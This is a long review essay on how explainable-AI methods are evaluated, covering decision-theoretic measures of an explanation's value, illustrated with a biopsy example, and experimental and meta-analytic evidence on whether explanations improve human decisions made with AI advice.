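### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research papers. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases that suggest a test on people, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and checked the 253 matches by hand. Sixteen were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation, and 128 had one, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. A news article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, gives 126 instead of 128.

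The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%, because Suh and colleagues did not check the other 18,001 papers. Their list of phrases omitted "user study", a common name for such a test. The abstract of Buçinca and colleagues' paper contains none of the listed phrases, although it describes two online experiments and an in-person study. The total also includes papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, where a test on users may be unnecessary.

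Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search missed nine out of ten tests, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite Nauta and colleagues' review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated an explanation with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. One in five is a more credible estimate for papers of that kind, but even so, most researchers publish explanation methods without testing whether people understand them.

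Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were weak. Some researchers only asked people whether they thought the result was explainable. Others compared their own method with an obviously bad explanation that had grammatical errors or faulty logic. Many studies tested students when the intended users were doctors or pilots, and some tested only two or three experts. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

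## How much can an explanation be worth to the person who decides?

A physician can understand an explanation perfectly and still make the same decisions as before. When researchers measure decisions directly, they often find little improvement. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post, notes that this result is hard to interpret, because the explanation may have been poor or the task may have given it little chance to help. Guo and colleagues propose first measuring how much an explanation could help on the task. They treat an explanation as a signal and value it by how much it could add, or does add, to the expected utility of a decision.

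### The best that anyone could do

Their yardstick is an ideal agent who knows how often each signal occurs together with each state of the world. On seeing a signal, the agent works out the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The *rational benchmark* R is the agent's average result:

R(signal) = average over all values of the signal of [expected utility of the best action, given that value]

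Nobody with only the same signal can do better than this benchmark on average. The *value of information* is the difference between the benchmark and R(nothing), the best result from treating everyone alike.

In the biopsy example, 40% of patients have the disease, so a biopsy for everyone is worth 0.4. Doing no biopsies is worth 0.5, so R(nothing) is 0.5. An agent who learns only about x1 estimates the patient's risk of disease at 0.65 when x1 is present and 0.15 when it is absent. The agent then does a biopsy only when x1 is present, which is worth 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.575.

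| What the agent knows | Who has a biopsy | Expected utility | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nobody | 0.5 | 0 |
| x2 | patients with x2 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| x1 | patients with x1 | 0.575 | 0.075 |
| x1 and x2 | patients with both | 0.6 | 0.1 |

### Three values of an explanation

The *theoretic value of explanation* is the most that an ideal agent could gain from the features:

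theoretic value = R(features) − R(nothing) = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

The formula is the same for every explanation. Guo and colleagues intend this so that researchers can check the task before testing any explanation on people. If the value is tiny compared with R(nothing), even perfect use of the features would hardly improve on treating everyone alike, and researchers should probably look for another task.

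To compare particular explanations, Guo and colleagues divide the theoretic value into two parts. An explanation that reveals only x1 provides R(explanation) − R(nothing) = 0.075 on its own. The remaining R(features) − R(explanation) = 0.025 has to come from the features. An explanation that provides little on its own may still be useful. For example, a warning that the model is often wrong about young patients contains little information about any one patient's disease, but it may prompt the physician to use what she knows.

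The *human-complementary value* leaves out what people already use. Suppose a physician does a biopsy on every patient with x2 and ignores x1. If an ideal agent saw only her decisions, it could do no better than follow them, which gives 0.525. So

human-complementary value = R(features) − R(her decisions) = 0.6 − 0.525 = 0.075

An explanation that reveals x1 could supply all of this, because her decisions already reflect x2.

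The *behavioural value* is the change in what people actually achieve:

behavioural value = average utility with the explanation − average utility without it

If the explanation makes her act on x1 instead of x2, she gains 0.575 − 0.525 = 0.05. She still biopsies 100 of every 200 patients, but she finds 65 cases instead of 55. The 0.05 is two-thirds of what she could still gain. She would have to combine the two findings to get the rest.

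The behavioural value can also exceed the other two. Suppose she has misunderstood the test and does a biopsy on patients *without* x2. Her average utility is 0.375, although an ideal agent who saw her decisions would reverse them and get 0.525. If an explanation made her act on x1, she would gain 0.2, twice the theoretic value. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign that the task is badly designed, because people would have improved just from learning how common the disease is. Here, that would show her that doing no biopsies is better than what she does now.

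Guo and colleagues estimated the first two values from hospital records that include chest radiographs. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or a quarter of R(nothing). Alone, LIME scores, SHAP scores and examples of similar patients each provided much less, though the examples provided more than the scores. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the human decisions captured almost none of the available information. But the researchers derived these decisions by applying rules to radiologists' reports, and no physician had made them. They used blood tests for heart problems to determine who was ill. So the figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about how well physicians choose patients for biopsies.

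A physician may also have information that is not in the model's features. Guo and colleagues test for this by giving the ideal agent the physician's decisions as well as the features. If the benchmark rises, the decisions contain extra information, and the higher figure replaces R(features) as the limit.

### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation is worthless to an ideal agent who already has the features and the prediction. In plain words, the proof runs as follows:

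1. A program computes the explanation from the features and the prediction, so two patients who match on both get the same explanation.
2. Sort all patients into groups that match on both. Reading the explanation does not divide any group further.
3. The share of ill patients in each group therefore stays the same, and so does the best action.
4. The agent can always ignore the explanation, so having it does no harm either. The benchmark is the same with and without it.

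The prediction is redundant for the same reason if the agent has all the features the model uses. LIME's random choice of copies doesn't change the conclusion, because random variation unrelated to the patient carries no information about her disease. Switching to another explanation method therefore doesn't change the value of information in the task, as Hullman notes in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*.

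The proof assumes that the agent knows how features and outcomes are related, which few real users do. A physician can see both findings without knowing the four risks. If the model's risks are accurate and an explanation shows her that x2 raises the risk from 0.4 to 0.9 in patients with x1, she learns something the ideal agent already knew. The proof also assumes that the agent has the features, but a patient may never have seen her own record.

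Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who expects an explanation to help must be assuming that people use the information less than ideally. The theorem therefore does not show that explanations are useless. Designers should be able to say what people are failing to do and how the explanation would help them do it. But if people use information imperfectly, the gap between their performance and the benchmark reflects both not knowing the risks and not using that knowledge well.

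### How people fall short of the ideal

In an appendix, Guo and colleagues describe three simplified decision-makers whom an explanation might help. A *misinformed* agent gets an inaccurate version of the features. Suppose the physician sees x2 correctly but misjudges x1 in one patient out of five. Her best option is to biopsy only the patients who *seem* to have both findings, of whom 76% are ill. Her expected utility is 0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.565, compared with 0.6 if she saw both findings correctly. If the model detects x1 correctly, an explanation that shows her the detected value could recover the 0.035 difference.

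A *misoptimizing* agent knows the probabilities but does not always choose the better action. In Guo and colleagues' formula, mistakes are more likely when the options are close in value. This physician would do a needless biopsy more often on patients with x1 only (0.4 against 0.5) than on patients with neither finding (0.1 against 0.5). An explanation could help her judge how much to rely on the model's advice, as in the earlier case of the faulty test for x2.

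An *uninformed* agent, like the alien that Chen and colleagues imagined, does not know how the features or the predictions relate to the disease. Only direct information about the outcome would help, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

Guo and colleagues argue that explanations can help a misinformed agent if learning from the explanation takes less effort than learning from the features. They did not measure this effort, which surely depends on the explanation. A physician could quickly read one score for x1, but some players of the tank game struggled with 24 bars.

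### Fake reviews and product reviews

Guo and colleagues then applied their method to data from two earlier experiments in which people judged texts with a model's help. In one, people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The utility was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a behavioural value of 0.10 means 10 more correct answers in every 100.

| Explanation of the prediction | Behavioural value | 95% confidence interval |
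|---|---|---|
| Highlighting of the words that mattered to the model | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Highlighting of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

People's decisions without explanations, treated as a signal, were worth about 0.1, which Guo and colleagues put at a fifth of the theoretic value. People could therefore have gained roughly 0.4 more, and the best explanation gave them about a quarter of that.

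In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Some explanations highlighted the words that supported the model's preferred answer, and others highlighted the words that supported each answer. A third, adaptive version switched between these two, and a fourth highlighted words that experts had chosen.

| Highlighted words | Books | Beers |
|---|---|---|
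| For the preferred answer | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| For both answers | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |
| Adaptive | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Chosen by experts | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |

None of these explanations clearly helped, and highlighting words for both answers made judgements of beer reviews slightly worse. Guo and colleagues found that, with one exception for books, the explanations added almost nothing to the information already in people's decisions. They say that applying their method beforehand would have predicted this disappointing result. That is plausible, but they already knew how both experiments had turned out. Publishing such predictions before running new experiments would be a stronger test.

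The benchmarks are also less certain than the behavioural values. Long texts are almost never identical, so an ideal agent that learned from the data could match each text with its known answer and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar texts and requiring the agent to do about as well on texts it has not seen. They warn that people's performance is then certain to stay below the benchmark only if people, like the agent, see the grouped information, but in these experiments people read the full reviews. The hotel data also did not include the explanations that participants had seen, so Guo and colleagues had to recreate them.

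### What the random highlighting implies

Random highlighting cannot reveal anything about a review or the model's reasons, yet it seems to have produced most of the gain that real highlighting did. The two differ by 0.03, and their intervals overlap so much that the true difference could be zero.

The most likely reason is that people followed the model's predictions more readily when something that looked like an explanation came with them. This raises their accuracy if the model is better than they are at spotting fake reviews. Highlighting might also have made them read more carefully. The behavioural value measures only the final decisions, so it cannot show which of these reasons is correct.

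The biopsy example shows how large such an effect could be. If a meaningless chart persuades the physician who acts on x2 alone to follow the model's advice, she gains 0.075, more than the 0.05 she gained from a true explanation that made her act on x1. But the chart would be just as persuasive if the advice were based on a faulty test.

*explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) considers the pragmatic view that even meaningless explanations have some value if they improve decisions where a human must have the final say. The post calls this "shaky footing" for a research programme. It is also a weak basis for a clinic's policy, because telling physicians how accurate the model is would be a more honest way to encourage them to use it. Experiments should include a random explanation for comparison. Without one, researchers would have credited the whole gain of 0.10 to the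 highlighted words, which may account for only 0.03 of it.

The random highlighting also shows a limit of the theoretic value. A large value means that people have room to improve, but we can't tell from it whether an explanation helps them by revealing the right information or just by making them more compliant.

### Auditing a model's training data

Guo and colleagues also tried their method on a task for developers. They trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. A judge had to decide which model had produced a piece of text. The researchers built the explanations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal numbers into many patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. The explanation described in words the one to five most important patterns.

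| Patterns described | Behavioural value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

According to the benchmark, three patterns provide almost all the useful information. The judge's accuracy kept rising with a fourth and fifth pattern, but even with five it was far below what an ideal agent could achieve. Guo and colleagues conclude that the judge did not extract all the information in the explanations, and suggest training as a remedy.

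However, the researchers asked a language model, Qwen3-14B, rather than a person to judge each case with a yes-or-no answer. Qwen3-14B had also written the descriptions of the patterns, so they may have been easier for it to interpret than for a human developer. The results therefore show how much the explanations helped Qwen3-14B. Simulated judges are an easy way to try out an experiment, but measuring a behavioural value for people requires human judges.

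### When can an experiment call decisions flawed?

A physician who is far below the benchmark may be reasoning badly, or the researchers may not have told her enough. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame people's reasoning only if participants could, in principle, have worked out the best decision. Participants must therefore know:

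- the actions they can choose from
- the possible states of the world
- how the researchers will score each action in each state
- enough about how signals and states are related to work out the probabilities

One of their imaginary experiments shows why the last requirement matters. Participants use a program that predicts delays to decide whether to book flights. They lose $0.50 for every mistake, whether they book a delayed flight or reject a punctual one. They know the program is correct for 80% of flights, but not how often flights are delayed. Participants who also see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

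Suppose the program correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a predicted delay is correct 80% of the time, and people should reject the flight. If only one flight in ten is delayed, a predicted delay is correct 31% of the time, and people should book. A participant who doesn't know how common delays are can't know whether to follow the prediction. The program also displays its "confidence", but participants could use this figure to decide only if they knew that it took the prediction itself into account.

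When participants do have enough information, Hullman and colleagues distinguish four reasons why they may still do worse than the ideal agent. In the biopsy example, the physician may:

- start with a wrong idea of how common the disease is (*prior loss*)
- misread the explanation (*receiver loss*)
- read it correctly but change her estimate of the risk too little or too much (*updating loss*)
- estimate the risk correctly as 0.4 and do a biopsy anyway, although the threshold is 0.5 (*optimization loss*)

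The physician may also have misunderstood the task, which can look like any of these losses. The distinction matters because a clearer chart can reduce receiver loss but will not help someone who applies the wrong threshold. To tell the losses apart, researchers need to ask the physician for more than her decision, such as her estimate of the risk.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of decisions made with AI, published from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, the tasks had a correct answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of these gave participants enough information in every condition. Three more did so in some conditions, 25 did not, and four were unclear. Only seven of the 39 judged decisions by the same rule that determined participants' pay. The sample doesn't cover studies since 2021, but it includes the period in which much of the evidence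 on explanations appeared.

Pay can also cause a problem if it gives people little reason to look at the information. Suppose an experiment pays $1 per unit of utility for 20 biopsy decisions. A participant who uses both findings perfectly can expect $12, and one who never looks at them and never does a biopsy gets $10. *A rational agent framework for improving visualization experiments* (2023) recommends comparing the value of information with the basic pay before an experiment. If the value of information is only a small fraction of the basic pay, a disappointing result may reflect participants' lack of effort.

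A randomised experiment that does not meet these criteria can still show that an explanation caused people to make more or fewer correct decisions. The behavioural values for fake reviews do not depend on what participants knew about how common fakes were. Without that information, however, researchers cannot conclude that participants reasoned badly.

Hullman and colleagues recommend recording a physician's own judgement first and treating it as one of the signals, so that the best decision depends on how reliable both she and the model are. This accounts for her expertise, which the criteria could otherwise seem to ignore. They argue that researchers who simply rely on what she already knows are also testing whether her beliefs happen to match their data.

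### When nobody knows the utilities

All these calculations require a utility for each outcome, but a clinic may not have these utilities, and its patients may disagree about them. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares signals at every possible threshold between two actions. If one signal is at least as good as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for every utility function, so the clinic can choose it without deciding on the utilities.

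In the biopsy example, x1 meets this criterion when compared with x2. It is better at every threshold between 0.15 and 0.65, and outside that range neither finding alone changes what the physician should do. If the two tests cost the same, a clinic that could afford only one should therefore choose x1.

In other comparisons, the better explanation depends on the patient's threshold. Suppose an alert tells the physician only whether both findings are present. At a threshold of 0.5, the alert gives an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 0.575 from knowing x1. At a threshold of 0.2, the alert gives 0.4, no better than doing a biopsy on everyone, while knowing x1 gives 0.425. This alert is the same as the original model's yes-or-no advice, so that advice can contain everything a patient needs at one threshold and be worthless at another.

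Guo, Wu and colleagues used the method to compare five models that detect heart problems in chest radiographs. The models were similarly accurate, but one provided the most useful information at every threshold tested, in steps of 0.01. This result is useful to a hospital whose staff cannot agree on how heavily to weigh a missed diagnosis.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also propose a worst-case value of explanation, the smallest that the theoretic value could be at any threshold. In the biopsy example it is zero, because someone with a threshold below 0.1 should have a biopsy whatever the findings, and someone with a threshold above 0.9 should not. The worst case over all thresholds is zero whenever the evidence leaves some uncertainty, so it is not much use. A clinic would learn more by considering only the thresholds its patients are likely to have. Between 0.1 and 0.2, for example, knowing both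 findings is worth at most 0.025, much less than the 0.1 at a threshold of 0.5.

### Explaining what people have missed

If the value of an explanation depends on what information people already use, designers could build explanations around the information people don't use. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests drawing people's attention to information that the model's predictions already reflect but their own decisions do not. Guo, Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a method called ILIV-SHAP. It divides up the *value of information* that the prediction adds to people's own decisions, whereas SHAP divides up the prediction itself.

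Return to the physician who does a biopsy whenever x2 is present. Learning about x1 changes what she should do in only one of the four groups:

| Findings | Her decision | Best decision | Gain from learning about x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | biopsy | biopsy | 0 |
| x1 only | no biopsy | no biopsy | 0 |
| x2 only | biopsy | no biopsy | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| neither | no biopsy | no biopsy | 0 |

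The average gain is 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075, which equals the human-complementary value. An explanation built on this principle would emphasise the absence of x1 for patients with only x2. Ordinary SHAP also gives scores to x2, which she already uses, and it does so whether or not she is about to make a mistake.

To calculate these gains, the designers need records of what people decide without help. They also have to consider features together, because two findings that are useless separately can be decisive in combination. For example, patients might be ill only when exactly one of the findings is present. The method can account only for combinations of recorded features.

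Guo, Wu and colleagues tested ILIV-SHAP with 421 people, who estimated the prices of 12 houses from six features and then revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers had disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One model used all six features and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that both models had an average error of about 14%, but the first could still supply information that people lacked.

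The table shows by how many percentage points people's average error fell when they revised their estimates, with 95% intervals.

| Explanation | Model with all six features | Model with four features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) |
| SHAP | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) |
| SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlighting | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |

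For the six-feature model, highlighting information people had missed reduced errors by about one percentage point more than SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). SHAP alone did not help. These p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat a person's 12 answers as if they came from 12 different people.

For the four-feature model, however, the same kind of highlighting seems to have made people's revisions worse than if they had seen no explanation. Guo, Wu and colleagues do not discuss this. Perhaps the highlighting led people to rely more on features they had already taken into account.

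The experiment also gives little support for using the value of information to choose a model. The six-feature model had the higher value of information, but across all three conditions it did not help people significantly more than the other model (p = 0.555), and without explanations it helped slightly less. In a separate analysis of four tasks from an existing dataset, the task where the model could add the least to people's decisions was not the one where people improved the least.

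### Objections to measuring explanations by decisions

*Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) argues that decision theory serves as a benchmark for people's choices, not as a description of how they make them. This answers the common complaint that a rational agent is the wrong standard because people are not rational. The benchmark would be much less interesting if everyone already met it. But the gap between participants and the benchmark still needs careful interpretation, because the ideal agent knows things that no participant could have learned.

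The objection that some decisions have no agreed truth is harder to answer. A biopsy eventually shows whether the patient was ill, but nothing comparable shows whether a court was right to be lenient or whether a film recommendation was good. Comparing signals at every threshold deals with unknown utilities, but it still requires a known outcome. Hullman and colleagues accept this limit and therefore left seven of their 46 studies out of the assessment. They regard such research as descriptive, meaning it can show how people respond but not whether those people decided well.

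Even when a question has a true answer, fixing a single utility function may hide legitimate differences in what people value. Hullman and colleagues reply that vague instructions do not reveal those differences either, because participants' answers may differ only because they understood the task differently. Researchers who want to know what people value should ask them in a separate study, and can then use the answers to set the utilities in an experiment.

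Another objection is that people may be entitled to an explanation whether or not it improves a decision. In the *Minnesota Law Review*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call post hoc explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design". They consider such explanations of little value to policymakers who want transparency, and discuss interpretable models as an alternative. By this standard, an explanation that leads to better decisions can still be faulted for being false.

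Decision theory can account for part of what the recipient needs, because contesting a decision is itself a decision. Suppose one loan refusal in ten results from a wrong entry in the applicant's record. The time and trouble of an appeal lower her utility by 0.2. The appeal succeeds only if there is an error, and success raises her utility by 1. Without an explanation, appealing has an expected utility of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so she should accept the refusal. If an explanation shows her the entries the model relied on, she can appeal only when one of them is wrong, which gives her an expected utility of 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08. The redundancy proof does not apply to her, because she could not see the lender's record.

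This calculation gives the explanation no value for the nine applicants in ten whose records were correct, although the lender may owe them reasons too. In this framework, utility depends on actions and their outcomes, so an honest answer has no value unless it changes what the person does. Adding utility for feeling respected would not solve this, because a convincing falsehood could produce the same feeling. If a lender owes reasons as a matter of respect, the test is whether they are true and the applicant can understand them.

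## Do explanations lead people to better decisions?

Researchers often justify explanations by saying they expect them to improve people's decisions. To test this, they need to compare people who decide alone, people who see only the model's predictions, and people who see the predictions with explanations. Without the group that sees only predictions, they may credit the explanations with an improvement that came from the predictions.

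### What the prediction adds and what the explanation adds

The experiment on fake hotel reviews, whose data Guo and colleagues reused, had all of these groups. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) used Ott and colleagues' dataset of 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by paid online workers. Their model, which adds up a weight for each word, correctly classified about 87% of the reviews held out for testing. Each group had 80 people recruited online, who each judged 20 of these reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

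| What people saw besides the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Showing people the model's prediction raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and highlighting the words that mattered most to the model added about 11 more. Highlighting without a prediction helped only slightly. But adding one sentence about the model's accuracy raised people's accuracy at least as much as adding the highlighting did. A person who accepted every prediction would have been right 87% of the time, well above the average of any group.

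People who saw the highlighting followed 78.7% of the model's predictions. If they had chosen at random which predictions to follow, they would have been right in 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71% of cases. They actually scored 72.5%, so nearly all of the improvement could have come from following the model more often, without getting better at telling when it was wrong. People who saw randomly highlighted words followed 73.4% of the predictions, significantly fewer than with the real highlighting (p < 0.001), so which words were highlighted affected how persuasive the highlighting was.

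Stating a model's accuracy can also mislead people. Lai and Tan told some participants that the model was right only 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. They still followed it more than participants who saw no figure. Adding that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times" reduced this effect, so a clinic that reports a model's accuracy should probably give it as a number of cases.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, asked participants to make judgments from facts about people instead of from texts. They divided 300 online participants into six groups of 50. Half the participants judged whether someone had a high income, and half whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For each task, one group decided alone, one saw a model's predictions, and one saw the predictions with a short rule produced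 by the Anchor method. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each whether they had been right.

On the income task, people did better with the model's predictions than alone, both without explanations (p < 0.01) and with them (p < 0.001). Adding explanations to the predictions made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, neither kind of prediction helped significantly. People were already right 63.7% of the time without help and the model was right only about 69% of the time, so its predictions could add little.

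The income results would have looked like strong evidence for explanations if Alufaisan and colleagues had left out the groups that saw predictions without explanations. However, they designed the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, and individual scores varied widely. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of three or four points.

### When people and the model are equally good

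Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that experiments in which explanations seemed to help had used models that were much better at the task than the participants. In the eight earlier studies they list, people with the model's help never did better than the model alone. For example, people judging the fat content of meals were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with the model, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. People estimating apartment prices had an average error of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with the model, but the model's own average error was $200,000.

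In such a study, an explanation can improve people's decisions just by persuading them to accept more advice. Bansal and colleagues therefore looked for tasks where accepting all the advice would not be enough. They recruited 1,626 people online and had about 100 in each group after screening. Two tasks involved judging beer and book reviews, and Guo and colleagues later reanalysed them. Each had 50 reviews, and the model was right 84% of the time. The third task had 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, and the model was right 65% of the time. People working alone were about as accurate as the model on all three tasks. Participants in the review tasks earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by always agreeing with the model.

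Everyone who received predictions also saw how confident the model was in each one. This was enough for people and the model together to be more accurate than either alone on every task. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time by themselves, the model 84%, and the two together 89%.

Explanations did not improve on this. When LIME highlighted the words that supported the model's answer, people judged 88% of the beer reviews correctly instead of 89% (p = 0.24). Each group had around 100 people with fairly similar individual scores, so a benefit of more than about one point is unlikely. This makes the experiment better evidence than the income task. Highlighting chosen by a human expert did not help significantly either, so the quality of LIME's explanations cannot be the only problem.

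The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's preferred answer improved decisions when the model was right and made them worse when it was wrong. People were more willing to accept its advice in both cases. On the book reviews, however, when the model was wrong, people who saw this kind of explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of its mistakes about books were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

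### How a person can improve on the model

We can work out what a person has to do to add anything to a model's accuracy. Let q be the share of cases where the model's advice is right, r the share of right advice that the person rejects, and c the share of wrong advice that the person catches. If there are only two possible actions,

accuracy together = q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × c

This is higher than the model's own accuracy, q, only if (1 − q) × c is greater than q × r, which means the person must correct more mistakes than they introduce.

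The biopsy model's advice is right for 80 of every 100 patients. If the physician rejects 5% of the right advice, she spoils four decisions, so she has to catch at least five of the model's 20 mistakes to do better than she would by always following its advice. If the model were right for 95 patients, rejecting 5% of the right advice would spoil almost five decisions, and she would have to catch all five mistakes.

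Now suppose an explanation makes her 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. She accepts eight more pieces of right advice and two more pieces of wrong advice, so she makes six more correct decisions. If an experiment compared her only with her earlier performance, the explanation would look like a success. But if she is equally likely to reject right and wrong advice, she can never get more than 80 decisions right, and she gets that many only by accepting all the advice.

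### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Some experiments had several groups or measures, so there were 370 effect sizes. Guo and colleagues mistake this figure for the number of studies.

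Effect sizes here are values of Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

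On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which the AI was right 73% of the time on every task. People who judged hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. People who identified birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is better than either alone. A likely reason is that people who know more about birds than the AI can also tell more easily when it is wrong.

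Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. That goes a little too far, because the result is an average over many kinds of explanation and task, and they acknowledge that they had too few studies to tell whether explanations help with some types of AI and not others. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that adding an explanation to any given system will improve decisions.

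Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for papers, read them and coded the results, finding 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the effect sizes allowed the second comparison.

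This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). This is the most favourable pooled result for explanations, but it is weak evidence that explanations caused the larger gains. The experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. We would also expect larger gains over people alone if explanations only made people accept more advice from an AI that was better than they were. A similar advantage over whichever was better, the person or the AI, would be harder to explain that way, but the paper doesn't report one.

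The software may also have made mistakes. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. Most disagreements involved papers the second agent could not open.

These findings may not apply to doctors or other professionals. Lai and Tan, Alufaisan and colleagues, and Bansal and colleagues all recruited online workers. The 2024 analysis included some experiments with doctors and found no significant difference between types of participant, but in the 2026 analysis online workers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). A physician can also use what she knows about her patients to catch mistakes, whereas an online worker usually has only what is on the screen.

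Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Suppose the physician ignores the biopsy model's advice and biopsies everyone with x1. In every 200 patients, she makes 50 mistakes instead of the model's 40, but she misses 15 ill patients instead of 35, while needless biopsies rise from 5 to 35. To a doctor who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, her decisions are much better than the model's. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

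### Where explanations have helped

Alufaisan and colleagues compared the tasks in earlier experiments to find out why the results conflicted. People who judged photographs of meals or looked for fake reviews had done better with explanations than with the prediction alone. Explanations had not helped people predict loan risk, reoffending, apartment prices or income.

The successful experiments probably didn't succeed because they asked simple either-or questions, since Alufaisan and colleagues asked such questions too and found no significant benefit. They suggest that the material has to be highly intuitive for explanations to help. This fits the results on meals but not those on fake reviews, where people working alone did no better than chance. An ordinary reader has no reason to see the word "my" as a sign that a review is fake. One of Lai and Tan's participants made the connection only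 because a fake practice review had many highlighted uses of the word.

In both the meal and fake-review tasks, the AI was far better than the people, so anything that made them follow it more would have improved their answers. But that advantage doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help. The apartment model was also much better than the participants, but showing them its weights did not make them follow it significantly more closely.

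The pictures of similar meals probably also helped by making some mistakes obvious, as with the churros. Highlighted words in a hotel review rarely reveal a mistake as clearly, because the reader does not know what a fake review looks like.

### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) turns this idea into a general theory. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the prediction is correct, and that revealing how the AI reasoned is not enough. They add that for most tasks, no method of explanation makes verification easy, which would account for many of the disappointing results.

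Suppose a program predicts that the left entrance to a maze leads to the exit. A person can check this by following a line drawn along the route and seeing whether it crosses a wall, but a list of features that influenced the program would not help them judge it. Finding the route might take ten minutes, but checking it takes a few seconds. Similarly, if a program labels a medicine unsafe during pregnancy and cites a page of the official leaflet, a nurse can check the warning by reading that page.

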